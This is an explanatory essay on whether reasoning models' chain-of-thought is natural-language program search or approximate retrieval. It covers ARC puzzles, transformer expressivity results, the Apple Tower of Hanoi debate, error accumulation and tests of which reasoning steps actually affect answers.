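# Whether reinforcement-learned chain-of-thought reasoning is program search in natural language

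## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and the other large AI laboratories soon released their own. These models do much better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, but researchers disagree about what the written working contributes. Some think it is a program in ordinary language, and that the model searches among many possible programs for one that fits the task and carries it out. Others think the working helps the model recall something close to what it saw in training.

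François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, put forward the program account on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its model o3. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs competitions on his puzzles, he described o3's core mechanism as "natural language program search and execution within token space". He thought o3 could put together a new program for an unfamiliar task, which earlier language models could not do. He regards that ability as central to general intelligence, though he did not think o3 was a general intelligence.

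Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in planning algorithms, holds the recall account. In a July 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he called what reasoning models do "approximate retrieval" and compared their written working to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. On this account, the exact words hardly matter as long as they help the model recall something useful.

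### Tokens, chains of thought and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word, word fragment or symbol) that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce an answer. The network gets its abilities from training to predict the next token in a vast quantity of human writing. The base model is the model before any reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

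The chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. It began in 2022 as a prompting technique, when researchers found that models gave better answers to simple logic and arithmetic problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. This could help because whatever the model has written becomes part of its input, so an intermediate result is available at the next step. A large part of the dispute is about whether models really use their chains in that way.

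Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trained models to write chains of thought routinely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method into three steps: generate several attempts, evaluate them with an outside signal, and make the successful ones more probable. The signal might come from an answer checker, a compiler, a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs. Suppose a model writes sixteen chains of thought for a sum whose answer is 42, and three of them end in 42. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens in those three become a little more likely and the tokens in the other thirteen a little less. It repeats this process on many other problems. In the simplest version, which DeepSeek used for its model R1-Zero, the score depends only on the final answer, not on the steps that led to it.

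*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) draws attention to two consequences of this training. First, the base model must already be able to solve the problem now and then, because if none of the sixteen chains ends in 42, the algorithm has no success to reinforce. Second, the trained network has the same architecture as before and still produces one token at a time, with only the probabilities changed. It has no separate search module, so any search inside a single chain of thought takes place in the text and in the ordinary workings of the network.

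### A grid puzzle and the programs that solve it

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, typically three, that each pair an input grid with an output grid. The grids are up to 30 cells by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values, usually shown to people as colours. The solver must work out the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs and apply it to a new test grid, with two attempts allowed. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge or language, only notions that small children have, such as objects and simple counting. Each puzzle follows its own rule, so nobody can prepare for it. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the original set scored 97% and 98%.

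In a puzzle whose rule is "mirror left to right, then turn blue to red", a row that reads blue, black, green becomes green, black, red. A person sees the rule in seconds. A computer can find it by program synthesis, which is the task of finding a program that satisfies a specification. Here, the specification is the puzzle's handful of demonstrations.

The computer needs a domain-specific language, here a small programming language made for grids. Suppose it has 20 operations, including "mirror left to right", "rotate by half a turn" and "turn blue to red". That gives 20 × 20 = 400 two-step programs. The computer runs all 400 on the first demonstration and discards every program that produces the wrong grid. If that demonstration has only one row, the incorrect program "rotate by half a turn" then "turn blue to red" also passes, because it gives the same result as the true rule. A second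 demonstration with two different rows rules it out. The correct pair of operations passes in both orders, because recolouring before or after mirroring gives the same result here, and either version solves the test grid.

At a thousand programs a second, a computer can test all 400 two-step programs in under a second. A rule that takes five steps has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, candidates, which would take 53 minutes to test, and one that takes ten steps has about ten trillion, which would take about 325 years. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, call this combinatorial explosion the main obstacle to program synthesis. They propose using learned intuition to narrow the search. Experience lets a chess player pick out a few promising moves and calculate only those in detail, and a neural network could do the same for programs. If the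 network narrows each step of the grid puzzle to three likely operations, the two-step candidates fall from 400 to 9 and the five-step ones from 3.2 million to 243. However, the search fails if the network leaves out an operation the rule needs.

Program search of this kind has five working parts, and one can ask of each whether a reasoning model has it.

- The **language** is the stock of operations and the ways they may combine.
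- The **interpreter** carries the operations out. In the grid example it is ordinary computer code, which mirrors a grid correctly every time.
- The **search** produces candidates and settles what to try next.
- The **evaluator** judges the candidates, here by comparing their output with the demonstrations.
- **Learned guidance** is the network's sense of which operations look promising.

A program is useful because the evaluator can run it on the demonstrations, where the right outputs are known, before the solver relies on it for the test grid. If the solver produces the test output directly, it has nothing to check that output against.

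### Chollet's case for search

Chollet's argument starts with ordinary language models, which don't produce long chains of thought. He describes such a model as a store of "vector programs", which are numerical procedures inside the network that each turn one kind of input into a suitable kind of output. A prompt acts like a database query that fetches one or more of these programs and applies them to the input. The network has too few parameters to store every case separately, so it has to build its programs from shared parts. Chollet thinks this is why language models generalise at all beyond what they memorised.

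He argued in October 2024 that they did not generalise far, and gave simple examples. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Language models could decode one when the shift was a value common on the internet, but failed when it was not. Another example was a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, and models got it right for familiar numbers and wrong for unusual ones. A system that had the general rule would answer correctly for any number. Results on ARC supported the same conclusion. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model without long reasoning, scored 5% on the first ARC set, while blind enumeration of programs, without any learning, could reach about 50%.

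On this account, solving an unfamiliar task requires a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a program that fits the task. Language models had plenty of functions but could not recombine them in arrangements they had not learned as a whole. A model could have learned to mirror and to recolour and still fail the grid puzzle, because it had never stored the two as one routine and could not assemble them on the spot. Chollet compares a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, with a road-building company, which can connect any two places as the need arises.

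o3 scored 75.7% on ARC's semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation. Chollet concluded that o3 was capable of recombination, and he proposed a mechanism that has all five parts. The language is English, or whatever the chain of thought is written in. The chain is the program, and the language model is its interpreter. The search runs over possible chains, perhaps somewhat like Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing systems such as AlphaZero use to explore promising branches of play. An evaluator model presumably scores the candidates, and the base model's learned tendencies guide the search. He noted two differences from symbolic program search. No computer can check these programs directly by running them, and the system depends on human-labelled examples of reasoning.

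Chollet presented this mechanism as a conjecture, saying that outsiders could "only speculate" about how o3 worked. His evidence was the jump in scores and the number of tokens o3 used. It used tens of millions on a single puzzle, which he took as a sign that it was searching through an enormous number of paths. But OpenAI had o3 answer each puzzle either 6 or 1,024 times, and independent repetition uses up tokens without any search inside a chain. OpenAI had also trained the model on three quarters of the public ARC training puzzles, which may have enlarged its stock of ready-made patterns. Neither fact refutes the conjecture, but the repetition could explain some of the token use, and the training could explain some of the jump in scores.

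Chollet and Mike Knoop, who started the ARC Prize together, also described o1 differently. Chollet's December article credited the whole o series with the new ability. In a talk eight weeks earlier, Knoop had described o1 as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", which sounds much closer to a better library than to a program synthesizer. But in the same talk he credited o1 with searching and backtracking over its chain of thought, so he had not settled on one description either.

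Later versions of the claim are more qualified. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* distinguished three things that "search" had covered: letting a model write one long continuous chain, recombining pieces of knowledge to make a better chain, and sampling many chains in parallel and taking a vote. By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought "can be interpreted as a natural language program" and credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to cope with what is new to them. They also added a restriction absent from the 2024 article, that the models adapt only where the underlying model already knows the broader domain. One can accept that a chain is a program without accepting the stronger claim that the model found it by search.

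### Kambhampati's case for retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) had already given his own account of ordinary language models, which closely resembles Chollet's. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many sources, whereas a database returns exactly what someone put into it. The model is therefore not guaranteed to reproduce even a text it was trained on. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval, and it explains both why the models seem creative and why they make things up.

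To test whether a system was planning or retrieving, he renamed the blocks and moves in Blocksworld, a classic exercise in which a planner must stack blocks into a given arrangement through a series of permitted moves. Replacing the names with unrelated words leaves the logic of every problem unchanged, so it doesn't affect conventional planning software. A system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the renamed problems, and GPT-4 did, solving 210 of 600 ordinary problems and 1 of 600 renamed ones.

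Reasoning models did far better. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems and 317 of the renamed ones. DeepSeek's R1 solved 582 and 256. Both sides can use these figures. Memory of blocks and towers can't easily explain o1-preview's success on more than 300 renamed problems, but a system that had grasped the rules should not lose nearly half its successes when only the vocabulary changes.

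They explain this by how the model is trained. During reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly guesses, a checker selects the successful guesses, and those guesses become more probable. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as "compiling reasoning into retrieval", and connect it with a saying they attribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence lies in shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part. This is also called amortized search, because the search takes place in training and the model later benefits from it without repeating it. In the grid puzzle example, the model may have tried dozens of wrong chains during training on puzzles that combine a reflection with a change of colour, while the checker rewarded the few that worked. Afterwards it writes "mirror, then recolour" at the first attempt. So the retrieval account does include something like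 program search, but most of it happens during training, with the checker outside the model.

What then do the intermediate tokens do? On Kambhampati's hypothesis they fill the model's context, the text it conditions on, with material that makes a correct answer more likely to come next. His group gives this a formal shape. Let T be the task, PA some additional text (a "prompt augmentation"), and Sol(y, T) the statement that the output y solves T. The claim is that for a given task there may be an augmentation for which

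P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T)).

The inequality means that the model is more likely to solve the task with the extra text, PA, than without it. Training teaches the model to produce such text itself. PA does not have to describe a procedure or even make sense, so a row of dots satisfies the inequality if it raises the probability of solving the task.

The inequality alone does not settle the dispute, because a correct program for the grid puzzle, written out in English and then followed, would also raise the probability of a correct answer. Chollet's programs are therefore prompt augmentations too. But the inequality does show that improvement from a chain of thought does not prove that the chain works as a program. Kambhampati also doubts that chains work as programs because, he thinks, the way language models learn makes an accurate step-by-step account of a solution much harder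 to produce than a good guess at the solution. He expects each model to have an "inference horizon", a limit on the length of procedure it can follow, and he expects more examples and better rewards to extend that limit without the model learning the general algorithm.

Kambhampati calls all this a working hypothesis and places reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He does not belittle their results. When Quanta Magazine asked him about an OpenAI model's solution in May 2026 of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, he said, "We are in wondrous times." Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took the other side, saying that the model behind that proof reasons as a human would. He also addressed failures that Apple researchers reported in 2025, which Kambhampati reads as evidence of the inference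 horizon. Bubeck said they no longer affect models from GPT-5.5 onward. He invited doubters to look at the chain of thought for themselves, but OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary of it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of their reasoning models private.

### Three readings and how to tell them apart

There are at least three possibilities, though Chollet and Kambhampati make it sound as if there were two, because "program search" combines two ideas and one can hold without the other. Suppose a reasoning model has just solved the grid puzzle.

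The model may have searched explicitly at the time of use. It tried a half turn, which the second demonstration ruled out, then a top-to-bottom reflection, which it also rejected, before finding the right pair of operations. Or it may have composed a new program with hardly any search, writing down two operations it had never met together almost immediately and then following its own instructions. Or it may have retrieved a stored pattern, having met this rule or a similar one in training, in which case the text about mirrors and colours helped retrieve the pattern but did not direct the work.

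The finished answer looks the same in all three cases. The differences show when an experimenter interferes.

| What the experimenter does | Search at the time of use | New program, little search | Stored pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the number of candidates the model may try | Accuracy falls, most of all on long rules | Little change | Little change |
| Trains a model on mirroring and on recolouring, but never on both together | It solves the pair after some failed tries | It solves the pair almost at once | It fails, or applies the nearest familiar rule |
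| Swaps the colour names for arbitrary symbols | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Changes "red" to "green" in the written steps | The answer turns green, unless a check catches the error | The answer turns green | The answer probably stays red |

These predictions are for pure cases, and each test has a weakness. The number of candidates is the easiest to misread. Suppose a model only guesses, and each independent guess has a 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of k guesses is right, called pass@k, is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which reaches 92% at 50 guesses. If a checker can pick out the right guess, accuracy rises steeply with the number of attempts, even though the model recalled each answer separately. A better sign of search is that later candidates depend on how earlier ones failed.

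The test with the untrained pair is the most direct, but it requires knowing what was in the training data, which only the developers know for commercial models. Even ARC has lost some of its value for this purpose. Chollet and colleagues sent puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as bare arrays of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, and the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the correct ARC colour code. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. Experimenters who want to be sure a combination is new therefore tend to train their own small models, and then have to argue that the result carries over to large ones.

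One model may also fit different readings on different occasions. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000, and both solved it. Ninety-six tokens are enough to state a rule but allow very little searching for one. The longer chain could contain hundreds of attempts, or a lot of padding.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a new program and a stored pattern, because patterns can be abstract. A model might have stored "some reflection, then some change of colour" as a template with two blanks, and fill them in correctly for a pair that was not in its training data. Kambhampati could call this stitching together, and Chollet could call it recombination. Both treat the distinction as a matter of degree. Their accounts differ on how distance from the training data affects success. If approximate retrieval is the right description,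 success should decline as a task becomes less similar to anything in the training data, even when every operation in it is familiar.

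## Whether a chain of thought can serve as a program

According to Chollet, a reasoning model writes its programs in English and runs them itself. Theorists have worked out what such an interpreter could do in principle, and experimenters have measured how many steps real models complete before making a mistake.

### What a model gains by writing things down

Almost all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but only after the layer below has finished. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token, however long the input is.

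Some tasks need more than that. Suppose five people sit in five chairs and swap places, two at a time, following a list of a thousand swaps. Finding the final seating by going through the list in order takes a thousand steps. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. But a million swaps take twenty rounds, and a long enough list needs more rounds than the network has layers. Theorists widely believe that no shortcut works for lists of every length with a fixed number of layers. A chain of thought avoids this limit because the model can write down the seating after each swap and use all its layers again for the next.

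*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a model's gain from writing depends on how the number of written tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

| Tokens written | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log n (ten for an input of a thousand tokens) | At most the class L, which a computer can solve with very little memory |
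| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the chair problem with its 120 possible seatings |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the class P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

The proof for the longer chains simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can run any algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, with some set of weights, a transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The transformer adds up the machine's movements so far to find its current position on the tape, then retrieves the last symbol written there. A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as necessary, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results.

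These proofs use an idealised transformer whose numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. Its attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, weights the chosen tokens equally and ignores the rest. It also differs from common designs in two smaller details, the masking of tokens and the scaling of numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with numbers of fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without a chain of thought, the paper's transformer can solve only a class of problems even smaller than TC⁰. With T written tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided the vectors representing its tokens grow slowly as the input gets longer.

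Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks, three of which probably require serial work. One of those three was to combine a series of permutations, like the chair swaps. On the three serial tasks, networks with a chain of thought succeeded with only a few layers, while networks without one needed a great many layers or failed.

However, those networks had large amounts of training data made for the purpose. The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and training on ordinary text or reinforcement learning may not find them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of those words, and asked for the total. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately, it could not reliably add the numbers for even four words, whereas R1, the reasoning model built on it,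 could do so for over 100. But a network can add numbers in parallel, so theory doesn't rule out a correct immediate answer for a much longer list. DeepSeek-V3 failed because training had not given it suitable weights.

Newer models can do more without a chain of thought than older ones could, but not enough to make chains unnecessary. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5, answering immediately, could solve half of the tasks that take people about three minutes. The length of the tasks that frontier models can solve half the time this way has doubled roughly every 373 days, though the estimate ranges from 167 to 691 days.

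In these simulations, the machine's rules are in the network's weights and the chain is only scratch paper, whereas in Chollet's account the chain also contains the instructions. The theorems cover this case too, because a universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine and imitate it. A transformer that simulated a universal machine could follow whatever program appeared in its text.

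### A program for the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution for n disks is to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. The same method moves the n − 1 disks, and so on down to a single disk.

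*Planning with Transformers* (2026) turns this method into text that a language model can execute. The text begins with one instruction, to move three disks from the first peg to the third. The model replaces it with three instructions, to move two disks out of the way, move the largest, and move the two back. It then receives the next remaining instruction and either breaks it down or prints a move. Solving the three-disk puzzle takes ten of these exchanges and seven moves. In this format, the text is clearly a program, and the model is its interpreter.

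Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, the method gives M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The rule stays the same as the number of moves grows, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a model can keep executing a procedure.

Suppose the model makes each move correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The probability of getting n moves right is then pⁿ. A model that makes 99.9% of moves correctly therefore completes the ten-disk puzzle with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The longest task the model can complete with success rate s is ln s / ln p moves. The last column of this table gives that length for a success rate of 50%.

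| Reliability per move | Success with 8 disks | Success with 10 disks | Moves at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely show on a test of single moves, but a model that usually failed at ten disks would now usually succeed. On the same assumptions, any error rate above zero still makes failure almost certain on a long enough task.

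### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed much sooner than one might expect from their results in mathematics. They tested the models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, rows of red and blue pieces must change places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be left together. Blocks World is the stacking exercise that Kambhampati used. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

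Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle almost every time, but its chains of thought contained hardly any correct solutions for puzzles with eight or more disks. The models also began to write less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

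When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the model only had to carry it out, yet it failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before on both Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. This finding bears most directly on the program account. They concluded that the models were poor at following logical steps. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), arguing that the models could not reason reliably outside what their training had covered.

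Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple study within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows more generally that with N pairs and a boat for k people, the puzzle is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The mistake is serious, but it doesn't explain why models failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which is solvable in 11 moves.

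Lawsen also argued that models reached their output limit or cut their answers short to save space. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, so the output limit can explain failures above that size, but not at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before the limit. He thinks they ended their answers early to save space, which may be true of some answers, but Shojaee and colleagues also found wrong moves partway through.

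When Lawsen asked models for a short computer program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. They evidently had the algorithm in some form. But the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could produce it by recall. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from a Spanish robotics centre, repeated the Hanoi and River Crossing experiments. The Decoder reported that the paper largely confirmed Apple's observations but interpreted them differently.

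### Why accuracy collapses so suddenly

The pⁿ formula predicts that models will fail on long puzzles, but less abruptly than they did. If "almost every time" means that Claude solved the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time, the formula implies that it got each of the 31 moves right about 99.83% of the time. At that rate, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle 66% of the time. Its actual success rate on eight disks was close to zero, so at least one assumption behind the formula must be wrong.

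One possibility is that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a conversation about the word-adding task with deliberate errors in some of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the conversation contained, the worse ordinary models did on the next word, and larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. But those models started a fresh chain each turn and ignored their previous answers, so the result doesn't show whether an early error in a single long chain causes later ones.

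Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different explanation. They suggest that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting small errors add up over a long text. The model writes a wrong token only once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q that roughly counts the ways of going wrong. When q is 2, the probability of completing a task of length c simplifies to

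1 − exp(−1/(r c²)).

This curve stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly. If it gives 95% at 31 moves, it gives only 4% at 255, which is much closer to Claude's results. That comparison sets q to 2 for simplicity, whereas Raju and Netrapalli fitted both parameters to each model and task. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and the formula usually fitted well, while a formula that assumed independent errors did not fit.

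One task was a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with the disks numbered in random order, so that reciting the standard moves would not work. The prompt gave a rule for finding which disk to move at any point. Accuracy still collapsed as the required number of moves grew, following the predicted curve. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that noise, not a failure to reason, caused the collapse. The good fit makes their explanation plausible, but they didn't measure the noise inside the models, and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

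Some steps are also much harder than others. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt that showed only the current position. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% at any step. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2, at its low reasoning setting, had the same problem on larger boards. When the models failed, they had usually picked a legal and sensible move but copied the new position incorrectly, leaving out a piece from a long row of identical red ones or adding one to a row of blue ones.

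This difference determines whether repetition helps. If a model is wrong 8% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority vote among eleven attempts is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. But if it is right only 40% of the time and keeps making the same mistake, the vote is right 25% of the time. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a million steps of Hanoi without an error using step-by-step voting, but the method failed on large Checkers Jumping boards. Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the model look eight moves ahead from several recent positions and taking a vote among the results. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved boards with 15 pieces a side, which take 255 moves, in every run, while step-by-step voting solved none.

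### How far newer models get

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a reasoning model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The task is easier than Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, so one wrong intermediate total need not affect the rest. Still, GPT-5 followed a supplied plan far beyond the length at which the models Apple tested failed.

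Bubeck's claim that the failures ended with GPT-5.5 would fit this trend. He told Quanta Magazine that the failures came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, but he gave no figures. Pushkin and Abbé tested models only up to GPT-5.2, and their best results needed outside software to restart the model and count votes. Their tests therefore don't show whether GPT-5.5 can complete a long Hanoi puzzle in a single chain. Kambhampati would not be surprised if it could, since he expects further training to lengthen the inference horizon.

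### Whether the errors count against the program account

A person multiplying long numbers on paper is still following a procedure if they sometimes drop a digit, which becomes more likely as the numbers get longer. Most of the errors in these experiments are similar. They become more likely on longer tasks, and clearer notation reduces them. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which label each digit with its place, before multiplying them. It then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with ordinary numbers. Findings like this are evidence of flaws in the interpreter and, in the case of notation, the language, but they don't show that the model isn't interpreting anything.

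Apple's experiment with the supplied algorithm seems more damaging, since a working interpreter should benefit from a correct program. But if the models already knew the Hanoi algorithm and failed only at carrying it out, supplying it would not help. A better test would supply an unfamiliar procedure, or one with a deliberate mistake, and check whether the moves follow it. The Hanoi puzzle with shuffled numbers comes close to this, and the models followed its rule for a while before errors took over.

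The stronger evidence against the program account is that models don't always use the same procedure. With plain addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors rose and fell erratically with the length of the numbers, and the noise formula failed completely. When Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow a specific digit-by-digit method, the formula worked again. They suspect the model had been using different methods for different lengths. In the Apple study, Claude's first mistake came after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. A program with a constant rate of slips would, on average, go wrong at the same move in both. A model that recalled whatever method it associates with a problem of that size would be inconsistent in this way, but a program that starts by choosing a method according to size would behave similarly.

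Shojaee and colleagues saw another sign of recall in River Crossing, where Claude got only about four moves into an 11-move puzzle that had probably appeared less often in its training data than Hanoi. But the two puzzles require different abilities. A simple rule determines every move in Hanoi, while a model without such a rule for River Crossing has to search for a safe sequence of moves. A model could therefore fail at River Crossing even if it is good at following instructions.

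Unreliable execution therefore doesn't refute the idea that a chain of thought is a program, but it does make it harder to sustain the further claim that models search for programs when those programs are long. Program search tests each candidate by running it. Suppose a model has found the correct rule for a grid puzzle with three demonstrations, needs 50 written steps to apply it to each grid, and gets each step right 99% of the time. It will reproduce all three demonstrations only 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰). In the other 78% of cases, at least one output won't match, and the model may discard the correct rule.

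## Whether the written steps carry the computation

A model might benefit from writing a long chain of thought without following what it has written. The most direct way to test whether it follows the written steps is to change one and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has to find 3y − 79, where y = 2x − 21 and x = 51. It writes that 2x is 102, that y is therefore 81, and that the answer is 164. An experimenter changes the 81 to 82 and lets the model continue from there. If the model is executing the written steps, it will answer 167. If it still answers 164, it may have noticed the mistake, worked out y again from the question, or never used the written 81.

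A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the step mattered, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous. Researchers have also tried deleting steps, having the model rewrite them, replacing them with dots, and training models on steps from a different problem.

### Steps that make no difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, applied the test step by step to chains from eleven open models. They stopped the model after a given step, added the words "The final result is", and measured how probable the model then considered the answer it had reached with its full chain. They repeated this with small random changes to the numbers in the step. Let N be the resulting change in probability when the earlier steps are intact, which shows whether the step is necessary. Let S be the change when the numbers in the earlier steps are wrong as well, which shows whether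 the step can lead to the answer without their help. The step's "True-Thinking Score" is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|).

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average, which is a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When they deleted the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and asked it to answer from the rest, it did almost as well as before, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined its accuracy.

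These percentages probably overstate how much of a chain the model doesn't use. A model that has to answer after the third of ten steps usually can't, whether that step is right or wrong. It gives the final answer a probability close to zero in both cases, so the step gets a score close to zero even if all the later steps depend on it. Deletion tests can also understate a step's importance. Once the model has written y = 81, it no longer needs the line 2x = 102, but it may have needed that line to get 81.

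A training experiment avoids this problem, because the model had to produce the shorter chains itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains from which they had removed the lower-scoring half of the steps. Its chains on new MATH problems then averaged 488 tokens instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%, so at least a third of the original length was unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues report a 66% reduction, but their figures give one third.

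A chain of thought can be a program even if some of its steps are unnecessary. Ordinary software contains dead code, which computes values that are never used, and checks that do nothing unless something has gone wrong. Similarly, if a model checks that y is 81 and finds that it is, removing the check will not change the answer.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is harder to explain in this way. They put wrong numbers into the earlier steps but left a later self-check correct, and the check had no effect: the model still gave a wrong answer. In another example, the model followed the self-check and recovered the right answer. The researchers could also influence which of these happened by adjusting the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The same kind of sentence can therefore affect the answer in some chains but not others, and a reader can't tell which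 from the text.

### Sentences that decide the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided the problem with early steps by letting the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence in a chain, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model had to write a replacement. They discarded the continuations in which the replacement meant much the same as the original. They measured the sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers, which is zero when both sets contain the same answers in the same proportions.

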